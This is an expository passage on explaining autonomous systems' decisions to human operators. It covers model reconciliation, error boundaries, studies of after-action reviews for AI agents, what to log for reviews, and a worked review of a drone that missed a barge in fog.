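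Her model differs from the robot's in three entries. She does not know that moving requires a tucked arm, that moving requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso. Telling her that moving requires a tucked arm is enough. Her three-action plan no longer works, the best plan in her model now takes four actions, and the robot's plan makes sense.

Learning another true fact can undo the effect of a correct explanation. Suppose a colleague later tells her that the robot can move only with its torso lowered. She still does not know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so she expects a separate action for that, and the robot's plan looks wrong to her again.

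A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set of corrections after which the plan stays best in the operator's model, whichever remaining differences from the robot's model she learns about later. For the Fetch robot, the explanation must tell her that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. If she then learns that moving also requires a tucked arm, the plan is still best in her model.

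An operator who works with the same system for months keeps learning facts about it from colleagues, manuals and other debriefings. Monotonic explanations therefore seem better for reviews, even though they can be longer.

### How a program finds the explanation

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the operator's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets. It computes the best plan under each corrected model and stops as soon as the system's plan is the best. To save time, it prioritizes corrections that concern actions in the system's plan or in the plan the operator would expect.

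The search for a monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting from the system's model and putting the operator's mistakes back. The aim is to find the largest set of mistakes that never spoils the plan, whether they are put back alone or in any combination. Those mistakes can go uncorrected, and the remaining differences between the two models make up the explanation. When a combination spoils the plan, the program skips every larger combination that contains it.

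Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches by deleting random parts of a planner's model to imitate an ill-informed person. In block-stacking problems with ten differences, the minimally complete explanations needed only two or three corrections and the monotonic ones three to five, but in delivery problems with five differences, both kinds needed four or five.

The search for an explanation can be slow because the number of possible sets of corrections doubles with each difference between the operator's model and the system's, reaching 1,024 with ten differences. In one block-stacking problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Newer computers would be faster, but the time would still grow steeply with the number of differences. A two-hour search is too slow to use during a mission, but it could run overnight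 before a debriefing.

### Do people find such explanations useful?

In a second paper a year later, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with people in a mock search-and-rescue mission. In the scenario, a robot is inside a damaged building, and its commander is outside with a map from before the disaster. Rubble has since blocked some corridors, so the best route on the robot's map may look odd on hers.

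In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve of them had to show that each route worked and was the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten had to do the same with as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people can select what matters, but may not do so unless asked to be brief. The maps were small and nobody was in a hurry, which probably made it easy to mark everything.

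In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a route, had to judge whether it was the best one or merely workable, and could give up a few points for an explanation. After an explanation, most of them judged correctly. However, the researchers reported these judgements only for cases in which someone had asked for an explanation, so it is unclear how well people would have done without one. The study also tested whether people understood the route in front of them, not whether they could predict the robot's next one.

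Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their own map. The formula assumes that the operator can find the best plan in her own model as reliably as a computer. Evidently people cannot, or do not trust themselves to, though the low price of an explanation also encouraged them to ask just in case. A survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), adds that there may be several smallest explanations, and that users value them differently even though they are equivalent in theory. The number of corrections is therefore only a rough guide to how easy an explanation is to understand.

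A robot that always did what its commander expected would not need to explain anything, but in this experiment it would have taken higher-cost routes. The routes that looked best on the commander's map had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best routes. Explaining the robot's best routes took an average of 2.5 corrections.

Chakraborti and colleagues also noticed that an explanation given after the event can be shorter than one given beforehand. If the commander has watched the robot drive down a corridor that her map shows as blocked, she can work out that the corridor was clear. This is an advantage of waiting, but she could equally conclude that the robot can climb over rubble, and send it into a blocked corridor on the next mission. A reviewer who leaves something for the operator to infer should therefore check what she inferred.

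### When nobody knows what the operator believes

In these studies, the researchers knew the operator's mental model because they had created it. A real operator's beliefs are not written down, and she cannot list the wrong ones because she does not know which are wrong. This is a serious gap in the theory, but several practical methods can narrow it.

To find out how an operator thinks the system works, a reviewer can replay the mission up to a decision, stop, and ask her what the system will do next and why. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues asked people for such predictions before showing them the decision or its explanation, partly so that they would question the system instead of passively going along with it. The answers can also serve as measurements. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023)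 adapts item response theory, a statistical method used in educational testing, to estimate what people believe about an AI teammate's abilities.

However, correct predictions about ordinary situations reveal little. On almost every voyage, the officers of the Royal Majesty would have correctly predicted that their ship would follow its track. To expose their mistake, someone would have had to ask them about a failure they had never experienced, for example by asking what the position alarm would do if the receiver permanently lost its satellite signal.

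Another approach is to consider several models the operator might hold. Chakraborti and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a program could assign probabilities to different models and refine them in conversation with the operator. Take the supervisor whose drone flew on after a faint signal when she expected it to stay. She may believe that the drone treats every signal as a confirmed target, or she may know that it classed this one as uncertain but not that it prioritizes speed. A reviewer could address both possibilities, but the explanation would be longer. Or he could ask what she thinks the drone would report after a faint signal. If she answers "target found", she holds the first belief, and if "possible target", she probably holds the second.

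In *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*, Yeung (2020) used a program to choose each explanation in a series according to the person's current mental model. Online experiments suggested that this might help, but they used an indirect measure of how well people could interpret the system.

The operator can also ask the questions. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) deals with questions of the form "why this and not that?". If she asks why the drone did not stay at minute 120, the planner adds staying as a requirement and plans again. She can then compare the two plans to see how staying would have changed the outcome. This works without an estimate of her beliefs, and the reviewer can tell from her question what she expected. But she will ask only about things that struck her as odd, so her questions cannot replace the reviewer's.

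### The error boundary

Model reconciliation also depends on the plan looking odd to the operator. If the plan already makes sense to her, the smallest complete explanation is empty, however wrong the rest of her model may be. The Royal Majesty's officers expected the autopilot to follow the programmed track, and it did so according to the positions it was receiving. A program that compared the autopilot's plan with the one they expected would have found nothing to explain.

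The method also treats the system's model as the truth, but a system often fails because its model is wrong. The autopilot, for example, had no way to represent that its position was false. The system may be unable to supply information about such failures, so it has to come from testing, accident records and other operators.

For safety, the most useful thing an explanation can show the operator is when the system will fail (its error boundary), because her main decision is whether to step in. Other information is useful to the extent that it helps her make that decision. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) points out that an explanation can describe how a system works without making clear when it will fail.

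A hypothetical example shows why this knowledge matters. Suppose a drone completes 95 percent of its missions in clear weather but only 60 percent in fog, while its operator succeeds 80 percent of the time in either condition when she flies it herself. If one mission in five is foggy and she always relies on the drone, 88 percent of missions will succeed (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60). If she takes over only in fog, the success rate rises to 92 percent and failures fall by a third, without any improvement in the drone or her flying.

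| What the operator does | Successes in 80 clear missions | Successes in 20 foggy missions | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on the drone | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Always flies it herself | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Takes over in fog | 76 | 16 | 92 |
| Takes over in fog, but notices it only half the time | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Takes over in fog and in a quarter of clear missions | 73 | 16 | 89 |

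An operator who knows only the drone's average would never take over, because 88 is better than 80. A more precise average would not change that. She needs to know how the success rate differs between clear weather and fog.

The last two rows show how the operator can lose this gain. In one, she knows about the fog problem but doesn't notice the fog, so her situation awareness is wrong even though her mental model is right. In the other, she has learned too broad a rule, perhaps that the drone is unreliable whenever the light is poor, and she loses three of the four extra successes by taking over in missions that the drone would have handled better.

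An explanation of a system's limits should therefore describe conditions that the operator can recognise during operation. "The drone performs poorly on low-contrast images" may be accurate, but "the drone performs poorly when you cannot see the far bank of the river" is easier to act on. The explanation should also include how often the system fails in those conditions, because the operator should take over only where she would do better. If she would succeed only half the time in fog and the drone succeeds more often, she should leave it in control.

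*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls such statements behaviour descriptions, meaning details of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Developers find these patterns in testing and can pass them on to users. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) had people work with an AI whose accuracy fell to 60 percent. As in the fog example, information about the surrounding conditions helped participants understand the AI's limits and decide when to follow its suggestions.

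### Why some boundaries are easier to learn

Operators can also discover an error boundary on their own if they see the system fail often enough. Bansal and colleagues studied this with a game in which objects pass along an assembly line and a player must decide whether each one is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a button that always gives the right answer but earns nothing. The player earns 4 cents for accepting correct advice and loses 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. Because the researchers assigned defects at random, players could not learn to spot them and could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

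In one version of Bansal and colleagues' game, an AI called Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player lost money on a small red circle and learned to distrust small red circles. The player then lost money on small blue ones, learned to distrust those too, and later made a mistake with a red one again. They realised that colour was irrelevant only after about 45 rounds. A single sentence could have told them that Marvin gets small circles wrong. Bansal and colleagues did not test such a sentence, though they considered it promising to explain error boundaries directly.

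The researchers compared boundaries of different shapes, hiring 25 online workers for each version of the game. Teams scored lower when the boundary had two parts, such as "red squares and small circles", than when it had one. They also generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

Players also learned better when Marvin's errors were consistent. When Marvin was always right outside the problem area and usually wrong inside it, players made better decisions as the game went on, though they improved more slowly if the errors inside were less regular. When Marvin was wrong 85 percent of the time inside the area and 15 percent of the time outside it, players hardly improved and made the best decision only about half the time.

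That last result may exaggerate how hard irregular boundaries are to learn. Outside the problem area, a player who accepted Marvin's advice gained 4 cents in 85 percent of cases and lost 16 cents in the other 15 percent. The average gain was only one cent, so a player who understood the boundary perfectly might still have preferred the button. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying, but this could also have removed some who were trying but confused.

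Players also got more feedback than most operators do. They learned after every round whether Marvin had been right, and they saw dozens of rounds in one session. A supervisor may go months without seeing a failure, and may never learn that the system was wrong on a mission that turned out well. Even with so much feedback, players took 45 rounds to learn a simple rule, so operators need someone to tell them about rare failures.

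Developers can help by building systems whose failures are easy to describe. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a team may perform better with a slightly less accurate system if its errors are more predictable. They also recommend that updates avoid new errors in cases where users have learned to trust the system. *Navigating AI Errors* noted in July 2026 that few studies had compared different patterns of AI errors.

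### Several short reasons, or one long one

A reviewer who knows what to correct must still decide how much to say. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, tested this with 21 people who worked with software for autonomous underwater vehicles. These vehicles are out of sight and often out of contact, so the operator may see only a track on a map. Participants watched videos of three missions in which an operator typed questions such as "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?" and a program answered.

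One group saw every likely reason for the vehicle's behavior, explained in detail. A second group saw only the most likely reason, also in detail. A third saw every likely reason in a few words, for example that the vehicle was getting a GPS fix or moving to its safe depth. A detailed explanation would add that the vehicle was getting the fix at the start of a survey to improve its data.

The group given several short reasons rated its own understanding highest, at 5.86 out of 7. The group given several detailed reasons averaged 5.31, and the group given one detailed reason averaged 5.00. A single reason caused trouble partly because the program sometimes had to change its answer as more data arrived. This change will be less confusing to someone who has seen both possibilities from the start.

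These scores show how well people thought they understood the vehicle. Nobody tested whether they could predict what it would do. With seven people in each group, one or two unusual participants could have changed the results. The single-reason group's rating of their own understanding of how the vehicles work also rose from video to video and ended as the highest of the three groups, so the ranking might not hold over a longer series of missions.

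An earlier study by Kulesza and colleagues found that detailed explanations with several reasons worked best, but its participants were ordinary users of a song recommender. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues think that their experts already knew the details and found them tiresome. Model reconciliation would predict the same, because an expert's model differs from the system's in fewer places and so needs fewer corrections.

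The program's reasons came from an expert who had watched recorded missions and said aloud why the vehicle behaved as it did. This method works for any kind of software, but the explanation can only be as accurate as the expert. The program then put the reasons into fixed sentence templates, because its military and energy-industry customers disliked varied wording. Language models can now write such explanations fluently, but their wording would vary, and they could give plausible reasons that are false.

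### Pictures of attention and bars of expected reward

Many systems learn their behaviour by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and have no list of rules that could explain a decision. Researchers have tried to explain these systems' decisions with pictures. A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most influenced a decision. Reward bars show how much of each kind of reward the system predicts for each possible action, so a viewer can see, for example, that it avoided a target because it predicted that it would take damage.

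*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested saliency maps and reward bars on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and tried to predict each of 14 decisions before seeing it. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At the end, everyone wrote down how they thought the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

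Only the group that saw both explanations wrote clearly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. An earlier report on the experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), also compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, and the bars made a statistically reliable difference. The same comparison for saliency maps showed a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

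Reward bars improved people's predictions more than saliency maps did, but success varied greatly from one decision to the next in every group, and no group clearly got better over the session. People who saw both explanations had a disproportionately high mental workload, and in some situations they predicted worse than everyone else. Dodge and colleagues concluded that no single explanation was best for all the people and situations in the study.

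The gap between the two measures is worrying because an operator who can describe a system well may still be unable to predict what it will do next, and she needs that prediction to step in at the right time. Reward bars may have helped more with prediction because they show what the system values, which carries over from one decision to another, while a saliency map shows what affected one decision.

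Other evidence on saliency maps is also discouraging. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man-playing program's moves no better with maps of the objects that influenced it than with plain screenshots. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps and found that the explanations they drew were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They recommended using the maps to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test by changing the game and watching what the program does. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still use saliency maps on deep reinforcement learning systems mainly for exploration.

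The Pac-Man study also shows why explanations in terms of goals need care. In one situation, three quarters of the people who saw only a screenshot predicted that Pac-Man would go left, and almost all of them mentioned the cherry on that side. They assumed that the program wanted what a human player would want. But the program had learned only to collect reward, not the rules of the game. Its choices often match human goals, and then "it is going for the cherry" is a short and useful explanation. Otherwise, an explanation that cites a cause ("it moves towards this pattern of dots") may sound stranger but lead to better predictions. Before saying that a drone "prefers to finish quickly", a reviewer should check that this holds across many missions.

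The explanation an operator needs also depends on how she and the system work together. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) found that the effects of transparency and explanations in simulated missions varied with how much the person and the agent relied on each other. A supervisor who steps in only when something fails can manage with a good account of the system's error boundary and a few of its priorities. An operator who shares each task with the system also needs live information about its next planned action.

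## After-action review of an autonomous system's decisions

An after-action review is a structured discussion of what was meant to happen, what happened, why, and what to do next time. The US Army devised it in the mid-1970s to give soldiers feedback after training, and hospitals, fire services and transport organisations have since adopted it. An operator can use the review to compare what she believed about a system with what the system did. But the Army's method is for people reviewing their own work, so it needs some changes when a machine made the decisions.

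### The questions and their order

Before an Army review meeting, the leader collects data on the exercise. According to Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, the meeting opens with the rules and the training objectives. Before discussing what happened, the group goes over the commander's mission and intent, sometimes the opposing commander's too, and the tactics that applied. The leader then asks open questions and draws out different views until the group agrees on one account of what happened. The group then discusses why things went as they did and how to improve, and finishes with a plan for future training.

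In an after-action review, the group answers four main questions: what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and how to do better. The order is useful because each answer depends on the one before. The group can't judge whether a patrol reached a bridge late until they know when it was due, and if they start with causes, they will soon be arguing about events they haven't yet agreed on.

Gu, Siu and colleagues (2024) report in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* that military team members review the mission alone before they meet, and that they typically attribute each error to perception, decision-making or execution. Each type of error needs a different remedy. A pilot who never saw the other aircraft needs to look around differently, one who saw it but turned the wrong way needs a better rule, and one who chose the right turn but flew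 it badly needs practice. The same categories apply to a drone, which can miss a target, see it but choose badly, or choose well but fail to carry out the manoeuvre.

An after-action review should change later performance for three reasons. First, it makes people compare what they expected with what happened, which is how they revise their mental models. A busy operator may skip that comparison or explain away a mismatch. Second, it lets people share what only some of them know. On the Royal Majesty, for example, the chief officer knew that he had not seen the BA buoy himself, but the officer who relieved him did not know this. Third, it ends with a decision about what to do next time, which people are more likely to act on than a general sense that something went wrong.

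### Evidence from human teams

Debriefs improve performance in human teams considerably, though they require little more than time. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples with a total of 2,136 people. On average, people who held debriefs scored about two thirds of a standard deviation higher than those they were compared with (d = 0.67). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a debrief did better than about 75 percent of people without one.

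The effect was about the same for individuals and teams, and in simulations and real work. Debriefs worked better when their participants, purpose and measure of success matched, for example when a whole team discussed its teamwork and the researchers then measured the team's performance. A facilitator and a clear structure also seemed to help, though the evidence was weaker. Keiser and Arthur's (2021) later meta-analysis of 61 studies also found a benefit, which Dodge and colleagues describe as moderate.

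Both figures come from debriefs in which people mostly discussed their own work and could do it differently next time, so neither is an estimate of what an operator would gain from reviewing a machine. A drone will fly the same way next time unless its developers change it, so the review can improve only the operator's predictions and her choice of when to step in. The finding about matching suggests that such a review should focus on those choices, and that researchers should judge it by them.

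### A review procedure for AI agents

Researchers at Oregon State University adapted the Army's after-action review to AI agents and called the result AAR/AI. *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for people who know a field well but don't know AI, and who have to decide when to rely on an agent. An Army review spreads knowledge through a team, whereas in AAR/AI one person (the assessor) learns about the agent while a facilitator asks the questions.

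The researchers tried it on a version of the strategy game StarCraft II in which two AI players fight along two lanes. Each round, a player spends its income on buildings that produce one of three kinds of troops, and each kind beats one of the others. A player wins by destroying an enemy base or, after 40 rounds, if the weakest base on the board belongs to the opponent. The review in the first study went like this:

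1. The facilitator explains the game and how the assessment will work.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The assessor says what she thinks should happen in the next three rounds.
4. She watches the three rounds and describes what happened.
5. She says why she thinks it happened and notes anything good, bad or interesting on an index card. Only then does she see the agent's own explanation, and she thinks aloud about its reasons.
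6. She says whether she would let the agent make these decisions on her behalf, what she would change, and whether she would let it make this category of decision.
7. After the last round, she fills in a questionnaire about the whole session.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat throughout the game. The agent's explanation in step 5 was a tree diagram. It showed the current state of the game, the agent's four highest-rated actions, the opponent's likely replies and the state the agent predicted would follow. It then showed the actions, replies and predicted states for one more round. Each action had an estimated value beside it.

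When the assessor explains a decision before seeing the agent's explanation, she reveals her beliefs and has to work something out instead of just reading. Asking her for a prediction first has the same effect. Mai and colleagues cite education research in which good students explained the material to themselves, while poor students relied on examples.

The wording of step 3 is less clear, because "should" can mean what the agent is likely to do or what it ought to do. An operator may know that her drone will fly on but think it ought to stay. To find errors in her mental model, a reviewer has to ask what she expects the system to do, and can ask separately what she would have preferred.

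To answer the last question in step 6, the assessor has to generalize from one decision to a kind of decision, and so say where she would rely on the agent again. This is the part of the procedure that comes closest to addressing the system's error boundary.

### What assessors found with it

Mai and colleagues tried the procedure with 11 students who had taken no AI classes. Each session lasted up to two hours, with about 50 minutes spent in the loop. Many students said that the questions kept their thinking organised. One said they already understood the agent from experience with such games, so the questions did not help. Different questions led to different kinds of thought. More than half of the coded remarks answering the prediction question were about what could happen, while about half of those answering the question about changes were about how to achieve something.

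Some students read too much into the diagram. Several were certain that the agent was following a long-term plan, although it looked only two rounds ahead. A review can therefore leave someone with a new false belief, and an operator with this one might wait for the next stage of a plan that does not exist. Some students also found the questions repetitive. There was no comparison group, and fewer than half of the students had played this kind of game for ten hours or more, so the study provides better evidence of how the procedure feels than of how well it works.

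Dodge and colleagues reported those sessions again together with a second study, in which 22 people assessed the same agent with one of two explanations. One group saw only the actions that the agent considered and a value for each. The other could also open the states that the agent predicted would follow. Assessors who could see the predictions made 48 statements that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 in the other group.

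People who saw the predictions also found a different kind of fault, because they could compare the predictions with the next round. They noticed, for example, that the agent kept expecting an attack in the bottom lane when the enemy was busy in the top one. People who saw only the values reported four problems, all of them disagreements with the agent's strategy, such as its failure to spend all its money. Comparing predictions with outcomes is possible in a review but not in a live display, since nobody can check a forecast until the events have happened.

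More information had drawbacks here too. Among the 15 people who filled in a workload questionnaire, those given the predictions reported less mental demand and effort but more frustration. Of the 21 people whose screens the researchers could examine, ten only moved the diagram around and zoomed in, so the only explanation they got was what the screen showed at the start.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports the best test of the procedure, a controlled experiment with 65 participants. All had played strategy games for at least ten hours, and none had taken an AI class. They watched a recorded game that they knew the agent would lose, and looked for problems in its reasoning at two points where the game paused. The researchers had chosen ten bugs, five at each point, based on errors that the agent made naturally, and had exaggerated those that were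 hard to notice. In one, the agent predicted that the enemy would have two heavy troops next round, although the enemy had only one building that could make them and each building makes one per round. In another, the agent predicted a chance of winning of over 99 percent for one action and 0.1 percent for a nearly identical one.

A coin toss assigned 33 people to AAR/AI and 32 to a comparison group. Both groups saw the same explanation and predicted the agent's next move before watching it. The comparison group then had to say only what the agent had done. The AAR/AI group also had to say why they thought it had done so and what they would change. They could also label the problems they found, and they had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another.

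| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a bug | 18% | 12% |

The AAR/AI group did better on all ten bugs. The shares in the table differ by a factor of three. Khanna and colleagues write that the group's members were almost six times as likely to find any given bug, but that figure is an odds ratio. The difference in the last row was only just statistically significant.

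The AAR/AI questions helped considerably, but people still missed more than three quarters of the bugs, even though some bugs were exaggerated and they knew the game had been lost. An operator reviewing a mission that seemed to go well has much less reason to search for faults. Four out of five reports in the AAR/AI group also matched none of the ten bugs. Some of these may have been reasonable objections to the agent's strategy, but a reviewer should not treat everything an operator finds odd as a lesson.

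It is hard to tell which part of the procedure caused the result. The AAR/AI group had more questions to answer, could label problems, and had to finish each row of the diagram before moving on. Any of these could have made people more thorough. Both groups made predictions, so prediction cannot explain the difference between them.

In all of these studies, people assessed an agent but did not then operate it, share a task with it, or decide under time pressure whether to take over. Finding a fault in a diagram is evidence that a person has learned something about the agent, but it does not show whether they would recognise the same fault on a later mission in time to act.

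### Reviewing a mission that a person and a machine shared

Gu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a review tool, called After-Action Explanation, for people who work with the machine. In their test, a person and an AI agent have 15 minutes to build a house in Minecraft, a task similar to the one Paleja and colleagues used. The person opens the tool afterwards.

The tool plays two videos side by side, one from the person's point of view and one from the agent's. They share a timeline that marks the agent's decisions, so the person can jump to the moments when its behaviour changed. Seeing both views at once should help with the confusion that commonly arises when the agent acts on something the person cannot see, or misses something she can see clearly.

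A chat window appears next to the videos. The person types a question, and the language model GPT-4 answers it from two text files. One describes the mission and how the agent makes decisions. The other logs events, which can include the agent's actions and beliefs and the progress of the house. The model also receives the current time in the video so that it can answer questions about "now", but it does not receive the video itself.

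Suppose the agent keeps chopping wood when the person already has enough for the whole house. The agent's program has five phases, and it moves from one to the next as the house nears completion. The person can stop the video at that point and ask which phase the agent was in. If she learns that it was still in an early phase, she can see why it kept gathering wood and expect it to do the same next time.

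That answer can be accurate because this agent follows a decision tree and the log records the active branch. The test setting also has a second agent that runs on a language model, and the system's record of that agent's reasoning is mainly its conversation with the person. A chat window will produce equally fluent answers about both agents. Gu and colleagues cite two earlier projects, from 2023 and 2024, that used language models to explain robots from their logs, and both had trouble with accuracy. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but no model can report a reason that the log does not contain, so a reviewer should ask to see the log entry behind an answer.

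When they described the tool, Gu and colleagues had proposed but not yet run an experiment on how it affects later teamwork. People would build three houses with the agent, with or without using the tool after each one. The researchers would sometimes disturb the agent's perception, decisions or actions to see whether people could tell what had gone wrong. They would also measure how well the teams performed. This design comes close to testing the whole chain from review to the next mission.

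### Reviewing finished work instead of watching it

Because of recent office software, many more people now review a machine's work after it finishes. They give an AI agent a written request, it works through files and applications by itself, and they check the result. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which software developers did little live monitoring of their coding agents and relied more on checking afterwards. It also cites work by Zhou and colleagues on the drawback that errors build up unnoticed and take more work to repair. Developers can usually undo a bad change, but operators of ships or drones often can't, so their reviews can only help them prepare for the next mission.

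Wu and colleagues tested a program meant to make such reviews more accurate. It turns the record of a finished task into a diagram of its steps, and the user can open any step to see its input and output. Twenty regular users of AI agents judged whether an agent had correctly completed tasks such as screening job applicants or sorting news articles. Sometimes they had the diagram, and sometimes they had only the request, a list of completed steps and the final output. Every task contained an error, either in the request or in what the agent did.

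With the diagram, they judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions (65 percent), compared with 7 of 23 (30 percent) without it. They also remembered more of the agent's steps and answered more questions about the process correctly. How much the diagram helped depended on the error:

| Error in the finished work | Correct judgements without the diagram | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took an invented place for a real one in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
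| The request sent two groups of articles to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request left out a third list of books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The numbers in each row are very small, but the pattern makes sense. A missing list shows up as a missing branch, whereas the invented place was an error in content, and the steps around it looked normal. Many failures of autonomous vehicles are also errors in content. The autopilot of the Royal Majesty followed the right steps with the wrong position, and a diagram of those steps would have falsely reassured anyone who reviewed it.

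Accuracy also varied widely with how participants used the evidence. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One participant had checked that three applications had produced three entries, and compared this to trusting the total on a bank statement. The two who looked only at the diagram were both wrong. Participants who compared sources, such as the request and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. They chose whether to do this, so they may have been more careful people who would have done well anyway. Still, a reviewer loses little by making the comparison a fixed part of the procedure.

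Every task in the study contained an error, so someone who distrusted everything would have had a perfect score. This weakness matters for training because the results cannot show whether the diagram also helps people recognise good work, which operators need to do to rely on a system where it is reliable.

Participants then did a second, similar task and succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 13 of 23 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second task also did not test what they had learned from the review, because they used different tools in the two conditions. In one they edited the diagram and ran it again, and in the other they wrote a new request.

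### What a review needs on record

A reviewer can explain a decision only if someone arranged beforehand to record what went into it. Whatever the law may require an operator to keep, a useful review needs at least the following, all with times from the same clock:

- **Inputs.** This means what the sensors delivered, including any warnings about data quality that the system ignored. On the Royal Majesty, a record of only what the autopilot used would have left out the GPS receiver's mark that its positions were invalid.
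- **Mode.** The record should show each change of mode, and whether a person or the system made it. Otherwise a reviewer cannot tell a bad decision from a sensible one in the wrong mode.
- **Alternatives.** An operator who asks why the drone did not turn back needs to know whether it considered turning back, how it rated that option, and what it predicted would follow from each choice.
- **Confidence.** The reviewer needs the system's confidence at the time and the threshold it applied. A drone that ignores a signal at 59 percent when the threshold is 60 has a different problem from one that saw nothing.
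- **Human actions.** These include commands, takeovers and acknowledged alarms, and also what was on the operator's screen. Without the screen, the others in the room may assume that she knew things that the system never showed her.

Some systems only give each action a value, like the simpler explanation in Dodge and colleagues' second study, and have no predicted future to record. Another program can suggest afterwards what outcomes those values might have reflected, but the reviewer should present this suggestion to the operator as a guess.

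Gu and colleagues log events, such as a change of action or position, instead of taking readings at fixed intervals, because this keeps the file short enough to analyse easily. But a slow change may never trigger an event. Fog, for example, can thicken over half an hour without any single change large enough for a program to log, so conditions such as visibility and battery level are better recorded at regular intervals.

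A system's log contains the same errors as the system, so a log of the Royal Majesty's autopilot would have shown the ship on course when it was not. A review therefore needs at least one independent record of what happened, from a source such as a second position receiver, a camera or a witness. It also helps if operators write down their expectations before the mission, because the review is meant to correct those expectations, and hindsight bias makes them hard to recall once the outcome is known.

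### A worked review: the drone in the fog

In this invented example, a drone follows a plan like that of Miller's reconnaissance drone. It flies to a river, searches for a drifting barge during the second hour, and leaves at minute 120 if it has not found the barge. On this mission, fog comes in at about minute 80. The drone reports "no target found" and leaves on time. The next morning, a patrol boat finds the barge aground on a stretch the drone had searched.

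Before the review, the reviewer collects the drone's video and log, a recording of the operator's screen, and the patrol boat's report of where the barge was. From these he works out that the drone passed the barge at minute 95. Because the half-hour review is too short to cover the whole flight, he chooses two moments to discuss, minute 95 and the report at minute 120.

He opens by saying that the review is meant to help decide when to rely on the drone in fog, and that nobody is grading the operator. He restates the drone's objective, which was to search the whole stretch and leave at minute 120.

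**What was supposed to happen?** He reads out the note the operator wrote before the mission: "It will find the barge. If it can't see, it will warn me and I'll take over." The second sentence states a belief about the drone that they can check.

**What happened?** They watch the drone's video and the recording of her screen side by side. At minute 95 the barge appears as a faint grey shape. The log records 31 percent confidence that it is a barge, below the 60 percent threshold for reporting one. The drone stayed in search mode and kept its speed, and her screen read "searching, normal". At minute 97 she opened the camera view for five seconds, saw the fog, and went back to another drone she was supervising.

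**Why did it happen?** The reviewer first asks for her explanation. She thinks that the camera failed or a warning got lost, but the records show that the camera was working and the drone never sent a warning. He then explains that the drone rates how much each image looks like a barge but has no separate measure of visibility, so it treats a low rating in fog the same as a low rating over open water. The log also shows that it considered a slower second pass and rejected it because the low rating gave it little reason to look again.

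The drone can't distinguish "nothing there" from "can't see", but she believed it could. Once she corrects this one error in her mental model, both the silence at minute 95 and the confident report at minute 120 make sense.

They can also be used to classify the errors. The drone's error was in perception, since its decision to fly on was reasonable given the rating. The operator perceived the fog but misunderstood what it meant for the drone's search, which is a failure at level 2 of situation awareness.

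**What should change next time?** The reviewer asks whether she would let the drone make this decision again. In clear weather she would, and in fog she would not. One failure is thin evidence for a rule, so he checks the test results, which show that in fog she succeeds more often than the drone does. That supports taking over. She then suggests doing the same at dusk. Nobody has tested the drone at dusk, so they send the question to the developers and leave dusk out of the rule. She writes:

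> If I can't see the far bank in the camera view, I take over the search. I treat "no target found" for that stretch as "not searched". I check the view every ten minutes and hand back control when I can see the far bank again.

The rule includes a ten-minute check because the operator could still miss the fog while she looks after another drone. It also has her hand back control in clear weather, when the drone does better than she does. The reviewer also asks the developers to add a visibility warning, because until then the rule works only if she remembers it.

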